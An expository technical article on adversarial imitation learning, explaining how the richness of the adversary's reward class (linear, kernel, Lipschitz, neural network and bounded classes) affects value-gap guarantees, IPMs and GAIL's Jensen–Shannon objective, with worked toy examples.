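# How rich the adversary's reward class should be in adversarial imitation learning

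## Imitation as a game against a set of candidate rewards

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of methods for training a system to behave like an expert, using recordings of the expert at work. It belongs to imitation learning, the part of machine learning for tasks that give the system no numerical score, or reward, to maximise. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives robotic manipulation and the alignment of language models as examples of tasks where the reward is often unknown or hard to specify and showing the desired behaviour is easier.

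In adversarial imitation learning, a learner adjusts its behaviour towards the expert's while an adversary searches a set of candidate rewards for one under which the learner still scores worse than the expert. If the largest gap the adversary can find is small, the learner has matched the expert on every candidate in the set. The designer chooses the set. A match means far more when the set contains every function that a large neural network can compute than when it contains three hand-written rewards, which may be easy to match. The open question is what disadvantages the larger set brings.

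### States, actions and return

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$ (the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, say) and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and a reward function $r(s,a)$ attaches a number to each state-action pair. The quality of a policy under $r$ is its expected discounted return,

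$$V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon: with $\gamma = 0.99$ the return behaves roughly like a sum over 100 steps.

In imitation learning, the learner sees demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions produced by the expert's policy $\pi_E$, but never sees the true reward $r^*$. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, work in a strict version of this setting, where the learner cannot ask the expert for more data during training and receives no reward signal. The aim is to find a policy $\pi$ with a small value gap, $V_{r^*}(\pi_E) - V_{r^*}(\pi)$, which is the return the learner loses under the true reward by following $\pi$ instead of $\pi_E$.

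Behavioural cloning uses no adversary. It trains a policy by supervised learning on the demonstrations to predict the expert's action from the state, without interacting with the environment. Its known weakness is that a small mistake can lead the learner into states that no demonstration covers, where it makes more mistakes.

### Why visits are enough

The adversarial approach compares where the two policies spend their time. The tool for this is the occupancy measure, the normalised discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, define it as

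$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big[\,p_0^\pi(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1^\pi(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2^\pi(s,a) + \cdots\big],$$

where $p_t^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies sum to one, so $\rho_\pi$ is a probability distribution. If one writes out the expectation in the return and sums over time first, the return becomes an average over this distribution:

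$$V_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, p_t^\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

So return is linear in the occupancy measure and depends on the policy only through $\rho_\pi$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward. Ho and Ermon also use the fact that an occupancy measure determines its policy, since dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the action probabilities, at least in the states the policy visits. Matching the expert's occupancy measure exactly therefore amounts to copying the expert.

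A toy example shows how much a small difference between policies can change the occupancy measure. A car is either on the road or in a ditch, and it cannot leave the ditch. The expert always steers straight. At each step on the road, the learner steers straight with probability 0.9 and otherwise swerves into the ditch. The learner is therefore still on the road at step $t$ with probability $0.9^t$. With discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$, its occupancy of the road is $0.1/(1-0.81) \approx 0.526$, compared with 1 for the expert. If the true reward is 1 for each step on the road and 0 in the ditch, the expert's return is 10 and the learner's is about 5.26, so the value gap is about 4.74.

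### The game and the inequality behind it

Call the set of candidate rewards $\mathcal{R}$, the reward class. Adversarial imitation learning looks for a policy that solves

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \big[V_r(\pi_E) - V_r(\pi)\big],$$

where $\Pi$, the policy class, is the set of policies open to the learner. *EvIL* (2024) has the game in this form, over a fixed number of steps, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, use essentially the same game to bring a large group of earlier imitation algorithms under one description.

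If $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy and $\mathcal{R}$ contains the zero function, the value of the game is 0. The learner can guarantee a difference of 0 by playing $\pi_E$, and the adversary can keep the difference from falling below 0 by choosing the zero reward. The order of play can also matter, but *EvIL* assumes that both sets are convex and compact, in which case a minimax theorem makes the order irrelevant. Neural networks do not fit that assumption, and *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists the lack of a convex-concave structure among the main obstacles to a theory of the method.

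For a fixed policy, the inner maximum is a distance between two distributions. An integral probability metric, or IPM, is the largest difference in expectation between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ over all functions in a given class:

$$d_{\mathcal{R}}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{R}} \big|\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] - \mathbb{E}_\nu[f]\,\big|.$$

*Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) describes each function as an instrument for observing the two distributions, and the IPM as the largest difference that any instrument in the class registers. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) note in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that the absolute value is redundant if the class contains $-f$ for every $f$ in it. Most of the imitation literature assumes this symmetry.

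Now suppose that the true reward $r^*$ is one of the candidates. Then

$$V_{r^*}(\pi_E) - V_{r^*}(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi_E}}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r^*]\Big)$$
$$\le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi_E}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r]\Big| = \frac{d_{\mathcal{R}}(\rho_{\pi_E},\rho_\pi)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first line is the linearity of return. The second holds because a supremum over $\mathcal{R}$ is at least as large as the value at any one member. The adversarial set-up is attractive because nobody needs to know which member is the true reward. By minimizing the gap under the worst candidate, the learner also bounds the gap under the true one. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, make the same point in terms of tasks, saying that a small gap over a reward class controls performance on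 the tasks that the class represents.

Swamy and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for tasks with a fixed number of steps $T$, with $T$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. They also show that growth in proportion to $T$ is unavoidable in the worst case. In their example, the learner has a small probability of taking a wrong action at the start, which sends it off a cliff and leaves it stuck at the bottom for the rest of the episode.

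The example of the car and the ditch shows the effect of the choice of $\mathcal{R}$. Each class in the table contains the one above it, and all the functions take values between 0 and 1.

| Candidate rewards | IPM between expert and learner | IPM divided by $1-\gamma$ | True reward in the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants only | 0 | 0 | No |
| Also: 1 for any action except swerving | 0.053 | 0.53 | No |
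| Also: 1 on the road, 0 in the ditch | 0.474 | 4.74 | Yes |
| All functions with values in [0, 1] | 0.526 | 5.26 | Yes |

The actual value gap is 4.74. An adversary limited to constant rewards measures a distance of zero, even though the learner spends nearly half its discounted time in a ditch. Xu and colleagues also use constant functions as the extreme case in which the distance is always zero but the value gap can be large. The class that penalizes swerving gives a distance of 0.53, about a ninth of the actual gap. This distance does not bound the gap because the class does not contain the true reward. With the road reward included, the bound holds, here with equality. The largest class slightly overestimates the gap because its worst candidate rewards only driving straight on the road, and the learner does a little worse under that reward than under the true one.

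The overshoot can be much larger than this, since the inequality holds in only one direction. Suppose the road has two lanes, the expert always uses the left one, the learner always uses the right, and the true reward is the same in both. The value gap is then 0, but the IPM over all functions with values in $[0,1]$ is 1, its maximum. A rich class includes rewards that depend on differences irrelevant to the true reward, so the learner has to remove those differences too.

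### One round of GAIL

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) implements this game with neural networks. Its design comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data. In GAIL, the policy produces the data, and the adversary is a discriminator $D$, a classifier that takes a state-action pair and, in Ho and Ermon's convention, outputs the estimated probability that the pair came from the learner.

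1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states it reaches and the actions it takes.
2. Update the discriminator by a gradient step that increases the sum of two averages: that of $\log D$ over the fresh learner data and that of $\log(1-D)$ over the stored demonstrations. This is ordinary training of a classifier on labelled examples.
3. Hold the discriminator fixed and use $-\log D(s,a)$ as the reward. It is high where the discriminator takes the pair for the expert's.
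4. Update the policy by a step of reinforcement learning on that reward. Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move in one step, because their estimate of the gradient is noisy.

The policy step counts all the reward that follows an action, so an action that leads somewhere the expert never goes loses reward for as long as the learner stays there. In the toy case, the optimal discriminator outputs $\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_{\pi_E})$, which is about 0.32 for driving straight on the road and 1 for swerving or sitting in the ditch. This gives a reward of about 1.14 for each straight step and 0 for everything else, so a learner that swerves gets no reward from then on.

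The rewards change as the policy and discriminator train against each other. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this loop as mutual pressure, since a better discriminator makes reward harder to obtain and a better policy makes classification harder. Ho and Ermon call the discriminator a local cost function because it indicates how to change the current policy and need not resemble the true reward. When the policy matches the expert's exactly, the best discriminator outputs one half on every pair that either policy visits, so the reward no longer distinguishes between those pairs.

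### The discriminator's capacity as a reward class

A discriminator network with weights $w$ defines one reward function, $-\log D_w(s,a)$. The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains the reward functions for all permitted values of $w$, and each discriminator update moves from one member of the set to another. The architecture, the inputs and any limits on the weights therefore determine which rewards the learner can face.

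A recent system for language models illustrates the restriction. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, train a discriminator to separate expert answers from a model's own answers and use its output as the reward (their $D$ is near 1 for the expert, so the reward is $\log D$). The discriminator's only inputs are eight numbers for each answer: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of several topics, and the length. It is a logistic classifier on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, with 44 weights and an intercept. Two answers with the same eight numbers therefore get the same reward, even if their text is very different. Wiliński and colleagues note that the discriminator class determines which differences between expert and policy the reward can detect. They chose a small class so that people could inspect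 the reward.

Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that the IPM over a class is the negative of the lowest risk (average loss) that a classifier from that class can reach when it separates the two distributions. If a classifier $f$ incurs a loss of $-f$ on expert pairs and $+f$ on learner pairs, its total expected loss is $\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi_E}}[f]$, and the smallest value of that over a symmetric class is minus the IPM. Training the best discriminator in the class with this loss is therefore the same computation as finding the worst candidate reward.

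The correspondence is looser for GAIL itself. Its loss is logarithmic, which Ho and Ermon derive from a particular penalty on the adversary's cost function. With an unrestricted discriminator, it minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence up to a constant, which is not an IPM. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that, trivial cases aside, the total variation distance is the only IPM in the wider family of divergences that includes Jensen–Shannon. Theorists mostly set the logarithm aside. Chen and colleagues write GAIL directly as a minimax problem over a reward class. Xu and colleagues argue that a real discriminator does not attain the ideal divergence anyway, because it is a network of limited capacity, so an IPM over the functions it can represent is a reasonable stand-in. This idealisation seems fair for studying the effect of capacity, but a theorem about the IPM does not automatically apply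 to the GAIL code that people run.

The inequality involves the expert's true occupancy measure, but the learner has only the demonstrations, the same fixed set in every round. Training reduces the IPM computed on those demonstrations (the empirical match), while the value gap is bounded by the IPM computed on the expert's true distribution (the population match). Adding candidates to $\mathcal{R}$ makes it more likely that the true reward is among them, and so strengthens what we can conclude from a match. The remaining question is how adding them affects the difficulty of achieving a match, and of verifying from a finite set of demonstrations that the match also holds for the expert's true distribution.

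## How the richness of a reward class is defined and measured

In the simplest sense, one reward class is richer than another if it contains the other. If $\mathcal{R}'$ contains $\mathcal{R}$, then $d_{\mathcal{R}'} \ge d_{\mathcal{R}}$ for every pair of distributions, because the adversary can still choose any reward in $\mathcal{R}$. But most pairs of classes can't be ranked this way. For example, a class of rewards linear in twenty hand-made features and a class of small neural networks will usually each contain functions that the other lacks.

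Comparing classes by their span is less strict. Xu and colleagues define the span of a class as the set of all weighted sums of its members, plus any constant. Because averages are linear, if expert and learner have the same average for every function in the class, they also do for every function in the span. Two classes with the same span therefore assign a distance of zero to exactly the same pairs of policies, though the nonzero distances they assign can differ greatly.

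Neither comparison tells us how many demonstrations a class needs. That depends on its capacity, which has two common measures.

### Counting functions and fitting noise

The covering number $\mathcal{N}(\mathcal{R},\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of functions such that every member of $\mathcal{R}$ lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of at least one of them. The distance between two functions can be, for example, the largest difference between their values at any state-action pair. Bounds on estimation error usually contain the logarithm of the covering number. The covering number of a finite class is at most the number of functions in it, so *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) can allow extremely large finite classes, with bounds that depend on class size only through its logarithm.

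Rademacher complexity measures how well a class fits noise. Take $m$ recorded state-action pairs $z_1,\dots,z_m$ and give each a random sign $\sigma_i$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Then find the reward that correlates best with the signs, and average over all draws:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_m(\mathcal{R}) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i\, r(z_i)\Big].$$

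A class that correlates well with random signs can also pick up accidents of the demonstrations that the expert's true distribution does not share.

Suppose there are four recorded pairs, two in the left lane of a road and two in the right. Let $A$ be the sum of the random signs on the two left pairs and $B$ the sum on the two right pairs. If the class contains only the constants $+1$ and $-1$, the best correlation is $|A+B|/4$, which averages 0.375. Adding a reward of $+1$ in the left lane and $-1$ in the right, together with its negative, changes the best correlation to $(|A|+|B|)/4$. Each of $|A|$ and $|B|$ is 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the complexity is $(1+1)/4 = 0.5$.

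| Rewards on the four pairs | Rademacher complexity | Covering number at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| The constant $+1$ | 0 | 1 |
| Also: the constant $-1$ | 0.375 | 2 |
| Also: the lane reward and its negative | 0.5 | 4 |
| All 16 assignments of $+1$ and $-1$ | 1 | 16 |
| All functions with values in $[-1,1]$ | 1 | 10,000 |

Each class in the table contains the one above it, so neither measure decreases from one row to the next. But both are imperfect guides to estimation error in the game. Adding the constant reward $-1$ raises the Rademacher complexity from 0 to 0.375, although a constant reward has the same average under every policy and so cannot cause estimation error. Moving to the last class multiplies the covering number by 625 but leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged.

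### The standard classes and their distances

The oldest reward classes in imitation learning are linear. Each reward is a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i f_i$ of $k$ chosen features $f_1,\dots,f_k$ of a state-action pair. Ho and Ermon compare two limits on the weights. If the weight vector has Euclidean length at most 1, the worst reward has weights that point along the difference between the two policies' average features, and the IPM is the Euclidean length of that difference. Minimising it is called feature matching. If instead the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the adversary does best by putting all the weight on one feature, so the learner minimises its largest shortfall on any single feature.

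A kernel class replaces the hand-made features with a similarity score $k(x,y)$ between state-action pairs. Its functions are weighted sums of similarities to various points, and the class is the set of such functions with norm at most 1, where (for the usual smooth kernels) sharply varying functions have large norms. The IPM is the maximum mean discrepancy. Sriperumbudur and colleagues give its closed form, whose square, for population distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$, is

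$$\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

with $x,x'$ drawn independently from $\mu$ and $y,y'$ from $\nu$. The worst reward is high near the expert's pairs and low near the learner's. Linear rewards with a Euclidean limit on the weights are the special case in which $k(x,y)$ is the inner product of the feature vectors.

A 1-Lipschitz function changes by at most one unit per unit of distance between its inputs. The IPM over all such functions is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. On finite samples, Sriperumbudur and colleagues compute it with a linear programme that limits the difference in reward between each pair of data points.

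For neural networks with limits on their weights, Xu and colleagues use the name neural network distance. It has no closed form, and in practice gradient steps search for the worst reward. Finally, the class of all functions with values in $[-1,1]$ gives the total variation distance, $\sum_{s,a}|\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)|$. (With values in $[0,1]$, as in the car example, the distance is half of this.)

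These distances behave very differently even in a simple case where the expert always drives at lateral position 0, the learner always drives at lateral position $\delta$ metres, and everything else is equal.

| Reward class | Distance | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in speed alone, weight at most 1 | Feature matching | 0 | 0 |
| Unit ball for the kernel $e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2}$ | Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.10 | 1.41 |
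| 1-Lipschitz functions | Wasserstein | 0.10 | 10 |
| ReLU networks whose layers never stretch a vector | Neural network distance | 0.10 | 10 |
| All functions with values in $[-1,1]$ | Total variation | 2 | 2 |

Total variation is the same for a learner ten centimetres off as for one ten metres off, because a bounded reward can change arbitrarily sharply between nearby positions. The network class reaches the Wasserstein value here because a network can pass the position through every layer unchanged, but in general its value is lower. Xu and colleagues note that a network class cannot contain every 1-Lipschitz function, so an implementation meant to minimise the Wasserstein distance minimises something smaller.

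Some of the classes are nested. A ReLU network, whose hidden units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, is 1-Lipschitz if no layer stretches a vector, so the class of such networks lies inside the Lipschitz class. The kernel ball in the table lies inside both the Lipschitz class and the bounded class. Neither of those two classes contains the other. Position across a wide road is a Lipschitz reward that exceeds 1, and a reward that jumps from 0 to 1 at the lane marking is bounded but not Lipschitz. That is why the Wasserstein distance is below total variation in one column and above it in the other. If no two inputs are more than 2 apart, subtracting a suitable constant puts any 1-Lipschitz function in the bounded class. Which classes contain a linear class depends on its features, and a single feature that jumps takes it outside the Lipschitz class.

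Smoothness alone does not make a class small. Sriperumbudur and colleagues quote a classical bound on the logarithm of the covering number of the 1-Lipschitz functions (with values bounded by the diameter of the space, since constants are irrelevant):

$$\log \mathcal{N}(\varepsilon) \le N_{\text{space}}(\varepsilon/4)\,\log\big(2\lceil 2\,\mathrm{diam}/\varepsilon\rceil + 1\big).$$

Here $N_{\text{space}}(\varepsilon/4)$ is the number of balls of radius $\varepsilon/4$ needed to cover the input space. If distance is measured by the largest coordinate difference, the bound at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is about 74 on the unit interval and about 30,000 on a three-dimensional unit cube. The bound grows quickly with dimension, and robot tasks often have dozens of dimensions.

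### Scale, mixtures and weights

Doubling every function in a class doubles the IPM and the Rademacher complexity, and the covering number at accuracy $\varepsilon$ becomes the old covering number at $\varepsilon/2$. The class has grown by these measures, but the adversary can distinguish exactly the same policies as before. The guarantee does not improve, because the compatible coefficient (the total weight needed to build the true reward from the class) halves as the distance doubles.

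Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that the IPM over all real-valued functions, with no limit on scale, is 0 for identical distributions and infinite for all others, so it cannot measure how far apart two different distributions are. A comparison of richness should therefore fix the scale first, for instance by making 1 the largest absolute value in each class. Scale does affect training when the objective has other terms. Ho and Ermon include a bonus for the randomness (entropy) of the policy, and they point out that multiplying every function in the class by a constant changes the relative strength of that bonus, so doubling the functions halves it.

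Conversely, a class can gain infinitely many functions without changing the game. The convex hull of a class contains every weighted average of its members, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The gap between expert and learner under such a mixture is the same weighted average of the individual gaps, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and the IPM is unchanged. Rademacher complexity is also unchanged, because for fixed signs the correlation is linear in the reward too. In the four-pair example, the functions with values in $[-1,1]$ are exactly the mixtures of the 16 sign assignments, which explains the equal entries of 1. The covering number can still increase, because the cover must include the mixtures as well.

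Müller, in *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions*, works out how far one can enlarge a class without changing its IPM. One may add mixtures, sign flips, shrunken copies, constants and limits, and the largest class that results is the maximal generator. In his example of the Kolmogorov metric, the original class contains rewards on a single number, such as speed, that are 0 below some threshold and 1 from it upwards. Its maximal generator is the set of all functions whose total up-and-down movement is at most 1, which includes every increasing function with values between 0 and 1. An adversary limited to thresholds is therefore exactly as strong as one with this far larger set. For the IPM, two classes are equally rich when they have the same maximal generator.

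Parameter counts are a poor guide for a similar reason. Xu and colleagues consider ReLU networks with $L$ layers and set two limits on every weight matrix. The first, $b_s$, limits the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector, and the second, $b_n$, limits the sum of the lengths of the units' weight vectors. Their complexity measure is of order $L^{3/2}\, b_s^{L-1}\, b_n$, which does not include the number of weights. If $b_n = 3b_s$, at most three units in a layer of 1,000 can have weight vectors of length $b_s$, the longest the spectral limit allows.

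Chen and colleagues limit only the spectral norm, to 1, and their bound on the estimation error does grow with the width of the network. The two results are compatible because a spectral limit alone still lets a wide network use all its units. An identity matrix of any size has spectral norm 1, but the summed length of its weight vectors equals its width.

However, part of the benefit of small weights comes only from scaling down the output. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying every weight matrix by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. Tightening both limits by the same factor therefore produces a scaled-down copy of the same class, with lower measured complexity and the same span. Making the class less rich at a fixed scale requires changing the depth, the architecture or the ratio between the limits.

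### Hard limits and penalties

So far a reward has been either in the class or out of it. A designer can instead admit every reward and charge the adversary for using some of them. With a penalty $\psi(r)$, the adversary solves

$$\sup_r\ \big\{\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi_E}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r]-\psi(r)\big\}.$$

Ho and Ermon show that a hard class is the special case in which the penalty $\psi$ is 0 inside the class and infinite outside. If $\psi$ is constant, the reward is unrestricted and the learner has to match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. They reject that option for large environments because most state-action pairs never occur in the demonstrations, and an exact match would prevent the learner from visiting them.

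Chen and colleagues use both a hard limit and a penalty. Their rewards are linear, $\theta^\top g(s,a)$, with the limit $\lVert\theta\rVert \le \kappa$ and the penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. Let $\Delta$ be the length of the difference between the expert's and the learner's average features. The hard limit alone gives a value of $\kappa\Delta$. With the penalty, the adversary chooses weights of length $\Delta/\mu$ if that is below $\kappa$, and the value is $\Delta^2/(2\mu)$. In their experiments $\kappa = 1$ and $\mu = 0.3$, so for $\Delta = 0.03$ the penalty reduces the length of the weights from 1 to 0.1 and the value from 0.03 to 0.0015. The penalty removes no reward from the class, but it makes the learning signal fade as the learner approaches the expert. Gradient penalties, which are common in trained discriminators, also penalize rewards without removing them from the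 class.

With a penalty, the expert's advantage under the true reward $r^*$ is at most the penalised value plus $\psi(r^*)$, because the supremum includes $r^*$. A small penalised value therefore guarantees a small advantage only if $\psi(r^*)$ is also small.

### GAIL's penalty and the Jensen–Shannon divergence

Ho and Ermon obtain GAIL from one particular penalty. They state it for costs, which are negated rewards. In terms of rewards, it is infinite unless $r$ is positive everywhere, and otherwise

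$$\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi_E}}\big[\,r-\log(1-e^{-r})\,\big].$$

The penalty is lowest when the expert's state-action pairs receive a reward of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. It goes to infinity as their reward approaches 0 and grows roughly in proportion to the reward when the reward is large. The penalty is averaged over expert data only, so it does not penalize rewards on pairs that the expert never visits.

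Now write the reward as $r = -\log D$, with $D$ between 0 and 1. The penalty becomes $\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi_E}}[-\log D - \log(1-D)]$. Subtracting it from the gap between expert and learner cancels the expert's $-\log D$ term, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi_E}}[\log(1-D)].$$

This is the discriminator's objective in GAIL. If $D$ may be any function, its maximum is the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus $2\log 2$. In Ho and Ermon's convention, that divergence is

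$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\rho_\pi,\rho_{\pi_E}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,m)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_{\pi_E}\,\|\,m),$$

where $m$ is the equal mixture of the two distributions and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum p\log(p/q)$. For the car that swerves into the ditch it is about 0.46, out of a maximum of 1.39.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is an f-divergence, meaning that it averages a convex function of the ratio between two distributions. It is not an IPM. If one distribution is replaced by an equal mixture of both, every difference in averages halves, and so does every IPM. But for coins that land heads with probability 0.5 and 0.7, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.042, and moving the second coin halfway, to 0.6, reduces it to about 0.010, a quarter of the original. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove their general result differently, using the fact that every IPM satisfies the triangle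 inequality.

The two kinds of distance still constrain each other. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* derives the best lower bound on an f-divergence for a given IPM, of which Pinsker's inequality is a known case. Applying Pinsker's inequality to both terms above shows that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at least the square of the IPM over functions with values in $[0,1]$. For the coins at 0.5 and 0.7, this lower bound is 0.040.

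In practice, GAIL's discriminator is a neural network, so its reward class is restricted by the network as well as by a penalty. Sriperumbudur and colleagues describe the general form, $\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\{\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]-\mathbb{E}_\nu[\phi^*(f)]\}$, where $\phi^*$ is a convex function that depends on the divergence. This is an f-divergence when $\mathcal{F}$ contains all functions, and an IPM when $\phi^*(f)=f$ and $\mathcal{F}$ is a restricted symmetric class. With a network discriminator, GAIL's best value is only a lower bound on the ideal objective because the class is restricted, and it is not an IPM because the nonlinear term remains. Xu and colleagues write that setting the nonlinear term to zero and ending the network in a sigmoid recovers the GAIL objective. That seems wrong, because it gives a difference between two averages of $D$, while GAIL averages $\log D$ and $\log(1-D)$.

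The IPM is still a better stand-in for the restricted GAIL objective than this mismatch suggests, because the two agree on which learners match the expert perfectly, though they score the rest differently. This agreement holds if the class of network outputs $h$ before the final sigmoid contains the negative and all shrunken copies of each member. At $h = 0$ the discriminator outputs one half everywhere, and a small step in the direction $h$ changes the objective at the rate $\tfrac12(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[h]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi_E}}[h])$. Since the objective is concave in $h$, the discriminator can improve on one half exactly when some $h$ in the class has different averages under the two policies, which is when the IPM over the class is nonzero.

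## What a richer class buys: a guarantee under the true reward

The bound $d_{\mathcal{R}}(\rho_{\pi_E},\rho_\pi)/(1-\gamma)$ on the value gap assumes that the reward class $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward $r^*$. The designer usually can't check this, because people use imitation learning when nobody has written the reward down. The basic argument for a richer class is that it is more likely to contain $r^*$.

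The guarantee also holds under the weaker assumption that $r^*$ is a weighted sum of candidate rewards. If $r^*$ is only close to such a sum, the bound is looser by an amount that depends on the class.

### Rewards that combine candidates

Suppose $r^* = 2r_1 - 3r_2 + 7$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are in the class. If the expert's and the learner's averages differ by at most 0.01 on each of $r_1$ and $r_2$, they differ by at most $0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05$ on $r^*$. The constant 7 doesn't affect the difference because it adds the same amount to both averages.

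Xu and colleagues turn this into a general bound. They define the compatible coefficient as the smallest total absolute weight with which functions in the class, plus a constant, combine into the true reward:

$$\lVert r^*\rVert_{\mathcal{R}} = \inf\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^n |c_i| \;:\; r^* = c_0 + \sum_{i=1}^n c_i r_i,\ \ r_i \in \mathcal{R}\Big\}.$$

The coefficient is infinite if $r^*$ lies outside the span. The formula measures the total weight needed to represent the reward, although Xu and colleagues describe the coefficient as the minimum number of functions needed. If $r^* = 5r_1$ and no other combination of functions in the class represents $r^*$ with less total weight, the coefficient is 5 even though one function is enough.

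To prove the bound, take any combination that equals $r^*$. The constant cancels, so

$$V_{r^*}(\pi_E) - V_{r^*}(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{i} c_i\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi_E}}[r_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r_i]\Big)$$
$$\le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_i |c_i|\,\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi_E}}[r_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r_i]\Big| \le \frac{\sum_i |c_i|}{1-\gamma}\; d_{\mathcal{R}}(\rho_{\pi_E},\rho_\pi).$$

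The last step holds because no single candidate can show a larger difference than the IPM. Since this is true for every combination, it is true for the infimum, and

$$V_{r^*}(\pi_E) - V_{r^*}(\pi) \le \frac{\lVert r^*\rVert_{\mathcal{R}}}{1-\gamma}\; d_{\mathcal{R}}(\rho_{\pi_E},\rho_\pi).$$

(Xu and colleagues state their theorem for a match on finite data, which adds an estimation term that grows with the class.)

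The proof needs either the absolute value in the definition of the IPM or a class that contains the negative of each of its members. Xu and colleagues leave out the absolute value and assume only that the class contains the zero function, which is not enough. For example, if the class consists of 0 and one function $r$ on which the learner scores higher than the expert, the distance without the absolute value is 0. But if the true reward is $-r$, the coefficient is 1 and the value gap is positive. Their example of a network class has this problem because its networks end in a ReLU and never output a negative number. Adding the negative of every function to the class repairs the theorem without changing the coefficient, since its formula already uses the absolute values of the weights.

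Adding functions to a class cannot raise the compatible coefficient, because the infimum is still taken over every earlier combination as well as the new ones. If $r^*$ is among the added functions, the coefficient falls to at most 1. Adding functions also cannot lower the IPM for a fixed pair of policies, so the bound for that pair may go up or down. But for a given IPM, a smaller coefficient gives a tighter bound. If a learner's IPM is 0.01, its gap is guaranteed to be at most $0.05/(1-\gamma)$ when the coefficient is 5, and at most $0.01/(1-\gamma)$ when it is 1.

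No constant smaller than the coefficient gives a valid bound for every pair of distributions, at least when the number of state-action pairs is finite. If $\lambda$ is smaller than the coefficient, then $r^*/\lambda$ lies outside the set of mixtures of candidates and their negatives, shifted by constants. A separating hyperplane then gives two distributions whose averages under $r^*$ differ by more than $\lambda$ times the IPM. But these distributions may not both be occupancy measures of policies in the environment, so the bound can be loose for a particular task.

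### A small class with a very large span

The span can be far larger than the class. In *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) prove that an IPM of zero forces two distributions to be identical whenever functions in the span can approximate every bounded continuous function arbitrarily closely, even if functions in the class cannot. Even networks with a single neuron meet this condition if the input space is closed and bounded and the activation function is continuous and not a polynomial, because weighted sums of single neurons are networks with one hidden layer. For ReLU neurons, it is enough to allow weights up to some fixed size.

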